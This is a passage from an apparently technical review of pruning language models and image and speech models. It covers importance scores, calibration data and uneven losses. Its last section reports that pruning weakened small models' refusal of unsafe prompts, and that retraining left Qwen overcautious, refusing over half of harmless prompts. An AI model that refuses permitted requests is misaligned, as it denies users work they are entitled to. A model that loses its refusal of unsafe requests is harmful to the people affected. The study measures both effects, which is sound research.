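This method takes more computation because it must compute and factorise a table of correlations between all the units in a layer in every round. Its scores also add up only within a layer. Self-repair mostly happens across layers, so the method can still delete a head in one layer and its spare in the next.

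### Redundancy among experts

A mixture-of-experts layer has fewer units to choose from, but still too many combinations to test. There are 70 ways to keep four of eight experts, and about $2.4\times10^{37}$ ways to keep 64 of 128. Some methods search a sample of combinations or estimate Shapley values. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, October 2026) instead selects the experts to keep one at a time, favouring those that differ from the ones already chosen.

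They first averaged each expert's output over a calibration set and counted how many independent directions these averages effectively span. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the count never exceeded about 65% of the number of experts, which suggests that the experts' average outputs overlap considerably.

Their first method, PEEP, repeatedly picks the expert that explains the most of what the experts already chosen leave unexplained. If three experts have average outputs of (1, 0), (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.5), and two are to be kept, a ranking by size keeps the first two. PEEP keeps the first and the third, because the second adds no new direction. Their other method, DCEP, also takes into account how much each expert's output varies, and chooses which experts to keep so that every deleted expert is similar to a kept one. Both methods give more weight to experts that the router uses often.

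The table gives average scores in percent without retraining. "General" covers four multiple-choice tests. "Mathematics" covers two tests for DeepSeek and four for Qwen3.

| Model and experts kept | Tasks | Frequency | REAP | PEEP | DCEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 75% | General | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| | Mathematics | 24.9 | 21.9 | 26.5 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek, 50% | General | 29.7 | 37.7 | 38.3 | 37.2 |
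| | Mathematics | 13.3 | 7.1 | 14.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3, 75% | General | 71.2 | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 |
| | Mathematics | 73.7 | 75.1 | 78.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3, 50% | General | 29.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 56.6 |
| | Mathematics | 53.0 | 57.3 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

One of the two new methods has the best average in every row. But on general tasks the lead over REAP is never more than 0.8 points, and REAP does clearly better on some individual tests. With half of DeepSeek's experts, REAP scored 67.3% on the common-sense test HellaSwag, and DCEP scored 62.4%. The gains in mathematics are larger but less certain, because half of the Qwen3 average comes from two competitions with 30 problems each, where a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

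Whether choosing complementary experts is enough to beat one-by-one scoring depends on the model. When Wang and colleagues ignored how often the router used each expert, the overall average for Qwen3 with half its experts fell from 57.1% to 46.1% for PEEP, and from 58.8% to 51.0% for DCEP. REAP, which scores experts one by one, averages 56.6% on the same tests, so both methods beat it only when they also considered router use. One reason may be that an average output describes an expert only crudely, since two experts with the same average can respond in opposite ways to individual tokens. In DeepSeek, ignoring the router changed the averages by less than one point, and both methods stayed ahead of REAP.

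The selection takes little computation. Thirty-two calibration samples were enough for stable results, and choosing 64 of 128 experts takes about 6,000 comparisons per layer. But the method picks one expert at a time, which can miss the best combination, and it chooses experts in each layer without accounting for those removed from other layers.

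## How much do the scores depend on the data and on what is scored?

Every importance score, whether for one component or a whole set, comes from a particular collection of inputs and a particular measure of performance. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs and $T$ is the scoring target, a signed mean over the calibration set estimates

$$\mu_c(\mathcal{D},T) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[a_c^{T}(x)\big].$$

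A larger calibration set makes the estimate more precise. It doesn't help if users will send a different kind of input, or if the target leaves out something they care about, because then the score estimates the wrong average.

### Would another sample give the same ranking?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts for the task with two names. A connection's effect varied widely between prompts drawn from the same distribution. They also made 100 new versions of each dataset by drawing examples from it with replacement, and searched for a circuit on each one. These small changes in the data produced very different circuits.

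Suppose a component's effect has a standard deviation of 0.2 across inputs. Its average over 100 inputs then has a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{100} = 0.02$, which is too large to reliably distinguish true means of 0.02 and 0.03. If the two components' effects vary independently, it takes about 3,200 inputs to reduce the standard error of their difference to 0.005, half the gap between the means.

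Split-half reliability is a simple check for this problem. It is the correlation, usually a rank correlation, between the components' scores on two random halves of the calibration set. A value of 1 means that both halves give the same ranking, and a value near 0 means that the ranking is noise.

Because each half contains only half the data, this correlation understates the reliability of the full set. Let $V$ be the variance of the true scores across components and $N$ the variance of the sampling noise in the full-set scores. The noise variance in each half is $2N$, so the correlation between the halves is $r = V/(V+2N)$. The reliability of the full set is

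$$\frac{V}{V+N} = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses in a study of how irrelevant context changes models' answers. A correlation of 0.6 between the halves gives a reliability of 0.75 for the full set. The formula is derived for ordinary correlations, so it is only a rough guide for rankings.

One can also check whether the same components score highest on different data. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of language models that grade text, randomly split the data in half ten times and compared the 100 highest-scoring connections from each half. The overlap expected by chance was below 7%, and the actual overlap was several times larger. The paper treats this as evidence that the scores are stable, not that the circuit is right.

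Some of the instability that Méloux and colleagues found may come from their estimation methods. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a different gradient-based estimator gave circuits that were at least as stable when the data were resampled. It also reports that different prompt templates for the same task activate distinct circuits. An average over several templates could therefore be stable without describing how the model handles any one of them.

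### Scoring the answer or the reasoning

The choice of target matters especially for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra tested four such models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Two were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, tuned to follow instructions. The other two were DeepSeek models of the same sizes and from the same family, distilled for reasoning, meaning they were trained to imitate a stronger model's written solutions.

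The score for an attention head was the rise in loss from mean-ablating it. Mishra computed this on 128 correctly answered solutions, with three choices of target:

- the tokens of the final answer, with the reasoning still in the context
- the tokens of the reasoning
- the tokens of the final answer, with the reasoning deleted from the context

(One line of the paper's setup describes the second target as answer tokens too, but this contradicts the abstract and the results.)

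Scoring the final answer may test only whether the model can copy a number from earlier in the solution, such as the second 84 in "12 boxes of 7 make 84, so the answer is 84". In all four models, the loss on the answer tokens was between 0.00009 and 0.0036, which corresponds to a typical probability of at least 99.6% per token. Deleting the reasoning raised the loss by 1.24 to 1.65, which lowered the typical probability to between 19% and 29%.

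Ablating a head while the reasoning stays in the context therefore tests whether the model can still copy a number, not whether it could have worked the number out. In the distilled models, a single head accounted for at least 96% of the total importance when the answer was scored. The same head came first when the reasoning was scored, but scoring the answer ordered the remaining heads almost arbitrarily, and pruning depends on that order.

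Mishra ranked heads by their scores on the reasoning tokens and removed enough of them to halve a model's accuracy, then removed the same number using a ranking from the answer tokens. The tests used at least 500 problems outside the calibration set. For each seed, or repetition, Mishra drew new calibration solutions and recomputed the scores. The table shows the accuracy lost by scoring the answer instead of the reasoning, in percentage points.

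| Model | Intact accuracy | Heads removed | Seeds | Cost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5B | 63.0% | 40 of 336 | 5 | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 |
| Instruct, 1.5B | 74.0% | 44 of 336 | 5 | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 |
| Distilled, 7B | 71.2% | 118 of 784 | 3 | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 |
| Instruct, 7B | 91.2% | 118 of 784 | 3 | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, the models lost further accuracy in every seed. Scoring the reasoning had already left them with only about half their accuracy, so a further loss of about 30 points leaves them solving almost nothing. The 7B results are largely inconclusive. In the distilled 7B model, the three seeds gave losses of −7.2, 22.8 and −18.8 points, so the true effect could be substantial in either direction even though the average is near zero.

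The near-zero loss on the answer tokens can't be the whole explanation. Deleting the reasoning from the context gave the answer tokens plenty of loss to attribute, but pruning by this target was just as bad. The distilled 1.5B model lost 27.6 points and the other model lost 35.9. A model probably uses different heads to guess an answer than to work it out. Scoring the reasoning is better because it measures the loss on the text the model has to produce, and perhaps also because a solution has many more reasoning tokens than answer tokens, which makes the average less noisy.

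These results cover a single task, and only two models had enough seeds for a clear result. Mishra also scored heads by replacing their outputs with their averages but pruned them by setting their weights to zero, which can do much more damage, as Li and Janson found in GPT-2. A head whose average output matters could therefore receive a low score and still be harmful to remove.

### When accuracy and perplexity disagree

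Mishra also warns against judging a pruned reasoning model by perplexity, reporting that perplexity barely moved when accuracy collapsed. The detailed figures only partly support this. In the distilled 1.5B model, the loss on reasoning tokens was 3.18 higher after pruning with scores computed on the answer than with scores computed on the reasoning. That difference multiplies perplexity by about 24, so perplexity would have revealed the damage in this case.

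Accuracy and perplexity conflict most clearly in the 7B instruct model. Scoring the answer gave 20.5 points lower accuracy but also 0.35 lower loss, and therefore better perplexity. The accuracy difference could still be due to chance.

Such disagreements are unsurprising because perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text that is correct up to that point. To solve a problem, the model has to continue from its own earlier tokens, including its mistakes. A model that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of tokens gets through a 200-token solution without one only about 13% of the time, even though that error rate hardly affects the average loss.

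In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap in the other direction. They removed seven whole blocks from each of three models with 8 billion parameters, after scoring the blocks with two combinations of data and target. One was perplexity on C4. The other was how much more probable the right answers to common-sense questions were than the wrong ones, according to the model. The table gives average perplexity on three text collections, then average accuracy (%) on six question sets, for blocks scored once and removed together.

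| Model | Intact | Scored by perplexity | Scored by answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.2 / 74.6 | 19.4 / 55.5 | 40.8 / 58.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.3 / 75.9 | 21.0 / 59.3 | 166 / 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6 / 74.1 | 25.4 / 58.9 | 7,165 / 55.4 |

With a perplexity of 7,165, Qwen3 has practically lost the ability to predict ordinary text. It still answered 55.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with about 38% for guessing. As with merged experts, multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's ability to write.

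The two combinations of data and target also removed different blocks. Scoring by perplexity mostly removed consecutive blocks from the middle to the later part of the model, while scoring by answers removed blocks that were more spread out. Kim and colleagues conclude that a block is redundant only for a given target and dataset. They changed the data and the target together and used a single seed, so their experiment can't show whether the data or the target mattered more.

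They also compared seven ways of searching for the best set of blocks to remove. When the blocks of Llama-3-8B were scored by answers, removing the seven lowest-scoring blocks took about nine minutes and gave 58.0% accuracy. The most accurate search took over an hour and gave 60.9%, so accounting for interactions between blocks helped only modestly here. A more thorough search also cannot correct for a scoring target that ignores the model's ability to write.

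### How small can the scored components be?

A score can also be unreliable when a component is too small to have a measurable effect. Mishra found that removing a single one of the distilled 1.5B model's 250,880 MLP neurons changed the loss on the reasoning tokens by a median of 0.000024. A change the size of a rounding error shifted the loss by about 0.0001, so most single-neuron effects were too small to distinguish from the effects of rounding.

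Scoring groups of neurons instead gave these split-half rank correlations:

| Neurons per group | Split-half correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

The correlation stayed above 0.8 with more than 100 neurons. The 100-neuron threshold depends on the amount of data and the arithmetic precision, so it is not a general minimum. A head's effect can be measured individually because a head is much larger than a neuron, with 128 dimensions in these models.

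Adding up the single-neuron effects did not predict the effect of removing a group either. Mishra compared the two for 50 groups of 100 neurons. The sum was negative in all 50 groups, which implied that removing the neurons would lower the loss, but removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 of them. The group's effect was also smaller than the sum, at a median of about a tenth of its size.

Mishra describes this as cancellation between single effects. If the single measurements are right, the cross terms between neurons must be positive and large enough to turn a predicted fall in loss into a rise. But most single effects were too small to measure, so a tiny bias repeated 100 times could also produce a negative sum in every group. In either case, one cannot add up single-neuron scores to decide which hundred neurons to delete.

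Mishra's method for estimating neuron scores, attribution patching, also failed validation. Its ranking had a correlation of only 0.65 with true ablation, below the study's standard. The paper therefore draws conclusions only about groups of neurons.

### Subtracting general importance

To protect a model's reasoning, one might look for components that matter for reasoning but not for other text. Mishra computed a "reasoning-specific" score for each component by subtracting its score on matched text without reasoning from its score on reasoning. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues subtracted scores in a similar way to find neurons behind toxic replies.

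The new ranking of attention heads differed from the ordinary ranking about as much as it differed between the two halves of the data. The ratio of these two differences was 1.00, 1.08 and 0.97 for the top 5%, 10% and 20% of heads. There was therefore no evidence that the subtraction changed the ranking by more than noise.

Subtraction makes noisy scores noisier. Suppose two scores have equal variance, each has reliability $\rho$, and the correlation between them is $q$. If their errors are independent, the reliability of the difference is

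$$\rho_{\text{diff}} = \frac{\rho-q}{1-q}.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$ and $q = 0.8$, the difference has a reliability of only 0.5. Subtraction removes what the two scores share, which is mostly real signal, and leaves the noise from both. The method works best when the two kinds of text use clearly different components.

Mishra removed the neurons ranked highest by each score and measured how much the loss on reasoning rose. Removing the top 1% by the reasoning-specific score raised the loss by 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary score. At 10%, the rises were 1.47 and 1.68. Removing random neurons raised it by at most 0.085. The neurons ranked highest by either score therefore matter for reasoning, but the ordinary score is the better guide to which ones to protect to preserve it. The comparison measured only the harm to reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the subtraction could help remove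 a behaviour while sparing everything else.

### Different tasks need different layers

In *TELL-TALE*, Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025) scored layers by their effect on accuracy at a single task. Their method removes each layer in turn, measures the model's accuracy on a few hundred examples of the task, and permanently deletes the layer whose absence gives the highest accuracy. It repeats this on the smaller model until accuracy drops too far. They applied the method to five models and nine tasks without retraining.

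The layers whose removal gave the highest accuracy differed greatly between tasks. The table lists them for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, when prompted without worked examples.

| Task | Layers removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Hard (long mathematics problems) | 3 | 39.0% | 59.0% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 11, 22 | 25.4% | 28.2% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 21 | 48.8% | 53.8% |
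| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 21, 23, 28 | 85.4% | 85.9% |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 19, 20, 21, 29, 32 | 89.0% | 90.4% |

Removing early layers reduced accuracy on common-sense tasks to almost zero, but removing layer 3 gave the best result on GSM8K-Hard. The choice of layers was fairly stable when the number of examples changed. In Llama, the method selected the same layers for ARC-Easy, MMLU and GSM8K with 500 examples as with 1,000.

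Naim and colleagues also tried removing layers that seemed unnecessary for most tasks in a group. Deleting layers 19, 22, 23 and 27 raised accuracy on ARC-Easy slightly, from 87.0% to 87.8%, but lowered it on another set of common-sense questions from 72.2% to 64.7%. A layer can therefore appear to contribute little to most tasks of one kind and still matter for another task of that kind.

The improvement on GSM8K-Hard doesn't show that layer 3 makes the model worse at mathematics. When the prompt included eight worked examples, the intact model scored 60.67%, and no deletion improved on that. The examples and the deletion may have fixed the same problem, such as how the model lays out its answer. The tests also limited replies to 200 tokens, so a deletion that made the model more concise could raise its score without improving its reasoning.

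Choosing layers by accuracy also requires suitable calibration data, and can work less well than using a cruder score if the data represent the wrong task. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compared an accuracy-based score with cosine similarity, which rates a layer as dispensable if it barely changes the direction of the residual stream. Cosine similarity gave the best pruned version of Llama-3-8B with a standard calibration set, but the accuracy-based score gave the best one when calibrated on training examples from the tasks used for testing.

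### Calibration data for dense language models

Data also affect scores that don't measure accuracy, such as Wanda's. The most informative recent study for dense models (those without separate experts) is *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (Xu, Xing and colleagues, 2026). It compared 15 sources of calibration text, using 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens from each, and repeated the main experiments with eight seeds. The experiments removed between 30% and 60% of the weights from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B without retraining.

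The experiments used Wanda and SparseGPT. Both methods use the calibration data to score weights, but SparseGPT also uses the data to adjust the remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones. For each test, retention is the pruned model's score as a percentage of the intact model's. The table gives average retention in Llama-3.1-8B with 60% of its weights removed. MetaMath is a collection of mathematics problems, and the mixture has equal parts of general text, common-sense questions, code and mathematics.

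| Method and calibration data | General | Common sense | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, C4 | 41.7 | 80.6 | 1.3 | 12.4 | 34.0 |
| Wanda, MetaMath | 35.3 | 80.0 | 6.7 | 17.9 | 34.9 |
| Wanda, mixture | 40.9 | 79.8 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 37.8 |
| SparseGPT, C4 | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 40.0 |
| SparseGPT, MetaMath | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
| SparseGPT, mixture | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 58.8 |

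With SparseGPT, replacing C4 with MetaMath as the calibration data raised mathematics retention by 37.7 points and lowered general retention by 14.5 points. The mixture kept almost as much general ability as C4 and raised code retention by 51.9 points. It had the best average of all the calibration sets made from real text, even though each kind of text made up a quarter of it. Removing the code from the mixture cut code retention from 52.3% to 19.9%.

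The choice of calibration data matters more when more weights are removed. With SparseGPT, the mixture's lead over C4 was 4.6 points at 30% sparsity and 18.8 at 60%. A 2024 comparison by Williams and Aletras, cited by Xu and colleagues, removed at most half of the weights and found only modest differences in average accuracy on general tests. Xu and colleagues obtained a similar result when they looked only at the two common-sense tests that pruning damaged least, where accuracy under four calibration sets differed by at most 2.85 points.

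Wanda uses the calibration data only for scoring, so the data can affect its results only through the importance scores. In Llama, Wanda's averages under all the strategies in the main comparison lay within 4.4 points of each other, compared with 18.8 for SparseGPT. Much of SparseGPT's sensitivity may come from how it adjusts the remaining weights, but Wanda had also damaged Llama's code and mathematics so badly that there was little room for differences. In Qwen, where more of both abilities survived, the mixture beat C4 by 13.9 points under Wanda. This suggests that the scores depend on the data, and that the differences are easiest to see when pruning is heavy but hasn't destroyed the ability in question.

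The choice of data affects average scores less when Wanda prunes less heavily. At 40% sparsity in Llama, seven single sources gave averages within 2.7 points of each other, although mathematics retention ranged from 63.6% to 72.6%. The mixture averaged 82.7%, slightly below the 83.9% for Wikipedia text alone, so it isn't always the best choice despite its advantage at 60% sparsity.

Xu and colleagues checked the SparseGPT result on tests they had not used to build the calibration sets. In Llama, the average retention was 64.4% with the mixture, 56.6% with MetaMath and 44.4% with C4. These tests still covered the same four kinds of ability as the mixture, and all were in English. The benefit therefore carries over to new tests of the same abilities, but pruning could still harm an ability outside the mixture, such as the use of another language.

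Some tasks seem to need less careful matching. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) averaged results over three pruning methods and two sparsities, and found that the choice of calibration data had little effect on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing but a much larger effect on classifying the sentiment of reviews.

Models that reason at length can generate suitable calibration text themselves. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) calibrated SparseGPT on selected reasoning that the model had generated before pruning. Under heavy pruning, or pruning in fixed, hardware-friendly patterns, this text improved results by 30.9% to 47.7% compared with calibrating on C4. This agrees with Mishra's finding that the reasoning is a better basis for scoring than the final answer, although SparseGPT's adjustments to the remaining weights probably account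 for part of the gain.

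## What can be lost while average performance holds?

Suppose 1% of the inputs in a test depend on one behaviour. If pruning destroys that behaviour and changes nothing else, average accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. In general, if group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the test and its accuracy changes by $\Delta_g$, the average changes by $\sum_g p_g\,\Delta_g$. A model could therefore fall from 100% to 0% on those inputs, gain 1.1 points on everything else, and have a slightly higher average than before.

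A one-point drop is also easy to mistake for chance. At 80% accuracy on 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 points, although comparing two models question by question is more precise.

Mean importance scores have the same weakness, as with the expert needed for only one token in a hundred. The calibration set may also contain no examples of the behaviour. With 128 randomly drawn inputs, the chance of this is 28%, and in that case a component that serves only this behaviour scores zero under every combining rule.

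### Mathematics and code

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested each altered model on GSM8K, HumanEval+ (writing short Python functions) and XSUM (summarizing news articles).

A few layers seemed expendable, such as early ones in Qwen and some later ones in Llama. Removing certain others sharply lowered performance in mathematics or code, and the positions of these layers differed between models. Summaries stayed mostly stable, except when removing a layer made the model's writing break down in general.

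Shrestha and colleagues found more repetition, but it didn't match the losses. Earlier researchers had mainly blamed such losses on repetition, in which a damaged model gets stuck in a loop and never reaches an answer. Near the sharpest drops in Qwen and Llama, however, the text was still largely fluent. Without layer 24, Mistral gave valid answers and then rambled, so repetition rose sharply without a matching drop in its scores.

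Many failures came from errors in simple steps. One pruned model correctly worked out that a man had 32 chickens, each laying 6 eggs a day, then wrote that 32 × 6 = 364. To test arithmetic without a long reply, the researchers gave Llama 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle substantially lowered accuracy, so this damages the calculation itself as well as the written reasoning.

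Removing layer 23 of Qwen caused many mismatched brackets in the code it wrote. One wrong bracket makes a program fail, whereas a summary with a clumsy phrase still gets most of its marks. Part of the difference between tasks may therefore come from how heavily the tests penalize small errors.

### How much retraining restores

Shrestha and colleagues also removed a quarter of the layers and tried to repair the models. In the main experiments, they often chose which layers to remove by Block Influence, a score based on the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output. They then trained the pruned model to imitate answers that the intact model had generated for a collection of prompts. The table gives the pruned model's score after this retraining, as a percentage of the intact model's score. MBPP+ is another set of Python exercises.

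| Model | Multiple choice | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 85.9 | 25.9 | 38.9 | 29.8 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3 | 75.8 | 63.4 | 39.0 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5 | 32.9 | 28.3 | 39.8 | 86.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1 | 39.5 | 50.9 | 71.5 | 6.6 |

All four models would seem usable if judged only by their multiple-choice scores. Mistral's summarisation mostly survived the loss of single layers but collapsed after a deeper cut. The training text also mattered. Llama kept 75.4% of its summarisation score when trained on the intact model's answers, but only 6.8% when trained on the answers supplied with the prompts.

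Training on the tested task didn't close the gap in mathematics. Retraining all the remaining weights on GSM8K's training problems raised Llama's accuracy from 0.9% to at most 51.5% (79.3% intact) and Qwen's from 2.1% to 65.2% (89.4% intact). Mistral reached only 11.3% (46.1% intact). Imitation followed by reinforcement learning brought Mistral to 28.5% with seven layers removed, so these figures are not upper limits, though its accuracy fell again with further training.

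Far more training may not be enough either. Minitron, a published model that removes half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, was trained on about 94 billion tokens after pruning. Even after Shrestha and colleagues trained it further, it kept only 49.2% of the original model's GSM8K score. This is weaker evidence than their own experiments, because the cut was twice as deep and Minitron's makers had reported better results after more stages of training.

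Lighter pruning is much safer. Removing two layers from Qwen or Llama kept about 85% to 90% of performance and made the models 10% to 15% faster. Removing a quarter of the layers made them about 30% faster.

### Small models

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, measured six abilities in four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. One was function calling, in which a model writes a correctly formatted request to another program. They used Block Influence to choose which blocks to remove, then retrained the models on an even mixture of six kinds of text, again using answers from the intact models. The table gives the percentage of the original score that remained after pruning, after retraining on 1 million tokens, and after retraining on 4.48 million.

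| Model | Blocks removed | Function calling | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0 / 88 / 90 | 7 / 38 / 58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0 / 54 / 62 | 0 / 21 / 29 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 5 / 93 / 77 | 6 / 15 / 34 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 4 / 97 / 98 | 2 / 21 / 37 |

Pruning nearly destroyed mathematics and function calling in every model, but function calling recovered much faster. The mathematics training and test problems both came from GSM8K, so recovery on other kinds of mathematics could be lower. With more training, SmolLM2's function calling fell from 93% to 77% of its original score.

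Percentages of the original score can themselves hide a loss when a model can earn marks by guessing. Llama kept 76% of its MMLU score, which sounds like moderate damage. But it had scored only about 32% before pruning, guessing gives 25%, and the pruned model scored about 25%. If $s_0$ is the original score, $s$ the pruned score and $\kappa$ the score from guessing, Dhoka and colleagues calculate the corrected share as

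$$\frac{s-\kappa}{s_0-\kappa}.$$

For Llama this gives −0.05, so the pruned model had lost all its measurable knowledge. The estimate is imprecise because the intact model scored only seven points above guessing.

### Image classes and unusual photographs

Losses can also be uneven within a single ability. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 image classifiers at each level of sparsity, which let them separate the effect of pruning from ordinary variation between training runs. They removed the smallest weights gradually during training, then tested whether each class's accuracy changed more or less than overall accuracy. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images.

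| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes significantly affected | Images whose most common label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

At a 5% significance threshold, about 50 of 1,000 classes would seem affected by chance alone, so the result at 30% sparsity is weak evidence. At higher sparsities, far more classes were affected than chance would explain. Some of the affected classes improved relative to the average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain. Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, damaged classes less unevenly. One version using 8-bit integers affected 119 classes, compared with 372 when pruning removed 70% of the weights.

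The last column gives the number of images for which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the intact networks'. Hooker and colleagues call these images pruning identified exemplars. The intact networks classified only 39.8% of a sample of these images correctly, compared with 76.8% of all test images. This gap is partly due to the definition, since predictions change most easily for images near the boundary between two classes.

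To learn what made these images unusual, 85 people examined a sample of 1,230 images, about half of them exemplars. They judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20.1% of the exemplars and 8.9% of the other images. Classifying the image required telling apart very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, for 43.6% of the exemplars and 8.9% of the others. So some changed predictions are on images without a clear right answer, and others are real losses on difficult images.

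In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker and another group of colleagues trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. People with attributes that were rare in the training data were over-represented in the images most affected by compression.

Later results suggest that uneven damage depends heavily on the pruning method. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that one method could remove 90% to 95% of the weights without significantly increasing any measure of bias. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) studies small networks that detect attacks on internet-connected devices, and traces most of the uneven damage to a fixable fault in the pruning method, which pruned every layer separately. The paper also finds a smaller loss caused by pruning itself, and it does not dispute the earlier results on large image classifiers.

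Rarity alone is also a poor predictor of what a model loses. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) tested language models on common and rare facts under 35 compression settings per model. In nearly every setting, the models kept a larger share of their original accuracy on rare facts than on common ones, although their accuracy generally remained higher on common facts. A relative measure can favour a group that started with low accuracy. For example, if accuracy falls from 60% to 45% on common facts and from 10% to 9% on rare ones, the models keep 75% of their original accuracy on common facts and 90% on rare ones.

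### Speech recognition

In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) give an example in which performance worsens for one group while the average improves. Their system passes speech through Whisper, an OpenAI speech model, and then through a small connecting network to a language model that writes the transcript. They removed Whisper's last layers two at a time and retrained the connecting network after each cut. Because they removed the layers in a fixed order, the experiment tests the effects of pruning, not the quality of an importance score.

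The test used 26,417 recordings of English speech with information about the speakers. The table gives the word error rate in percent (lower is better) of the largest version of Whisper, which has 32 layers, for four of the seven ethnic groups and for the whole set.

| Speakers | Recordings | Intact | 2 layers removed | 8 layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3,854 | 13.7 | 13.1 | 26.5 |
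| White | 5,619 | 20.6 | 20.1 | 31.7 |
| Native American | 4,616 | 21.5 | 19.0 | 33.5 |
| Black | 7,799 | 27.2 | 28.1 | 51.0 |
| All | 26,417 | 21.6 | 21.1 | 37.6 |

After the first round of pruning, the overall error rate fell by 0.5 points, but the rate for Black speakers rose by 0.9 points. Black speakers provided about 30% of the recordings, so the overall error rate can fall even when a large group's rises, if other groups improve enough.

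That rise is uncertain. Its p-value was 0.009, but a simple correction for the seven group comparisons raises it to 0.063, and each system came from a single training run. The later change is much larger. After eight layers, the gap between Black and Asian speakers had grown from 13.5 to 24.5 points. The relative gap hardly changed, because the error rate for Black speakers was about twice that for Asian speakers both before and after. Even so, users have to correct many more extra errors for Black speakers than for Asian speakers.

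The damage was hidden in the overall error rate only for the largest Whisper model. In the two smaller models, the first cut raised that rate by 2.3 and 10.8 points. On a second collection of English recordings, the overall error rate rose from the first cut, and speakers with Indian and other South Asian accents had about 1.4 times the error rate of American speakers both before pruning and after eight layers were removed.

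Adapting the language model with a small number of trainable weights helped every group, but helped the groups with low error rates more. With ten layers removed, the adaptation lowered the error rate by 8.0 points for Asian speakers and 3.3 points for Black speakers. A better average after retraining therefore doesn't show that the worst damage was repaired.

### Refusing unsafe requests

Pruning can also unintentionally weaken a model's refusal of unsafe requests. Dhoka and colleagues tested their four small models on 100 unsafe prompts and 100 harmless ones. The intact models refused between 66% and 97% of the unsafe prompts, while the pruned models refused between 29% and 51%.

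A program counted a reply as a refusal if its opening contained a typical refusal phrase, and its labels matched a human labeller's on 92% of 240 replies. A reply that doesn't refuse isn't necessarily harmful, and the study didn't measure how harmful the answers were. Some may have been useless, because the pruned models had lost much of their ability to do anything else.

Retraining led to different balances between refusing unsafe requests and answering harmless ones. The intact Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. Retraining on the even mixture, which included examples of refusal, made the model overcautious again. It refused 59% of harmless prompts after 1 million tokens and 52% after 4.48 million.

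Dhoka and colleagues also tried an automatic planner, which divided the training text to maximise total predicted recovery across the six abilities. For Qwen, the planner assigned no text to safety, and the resulting model refused 6% of harmless prompts but only 50% of unsafe ones. With a version of the planner, SmolLM2 refused 8% of harmless prompts and 43% of unsafe ones, compared with 21% and 75% with the even mixture.

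The study's combined safety score hardly registered the change in Qwen. This score averages the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and the answer rate on harmless ones:

$$\frac{97+49}{2}=73 \quad\text{for the intact model},\qquad \frac{50+94}{2}=72 \quad\text{for the planned one}.$$

The model stopped refusing almost half of the unsafe prompts it used to refuse, but the score fell by only one point. Reporting both rates lets users see the trade-off and decide which balance suits their application.

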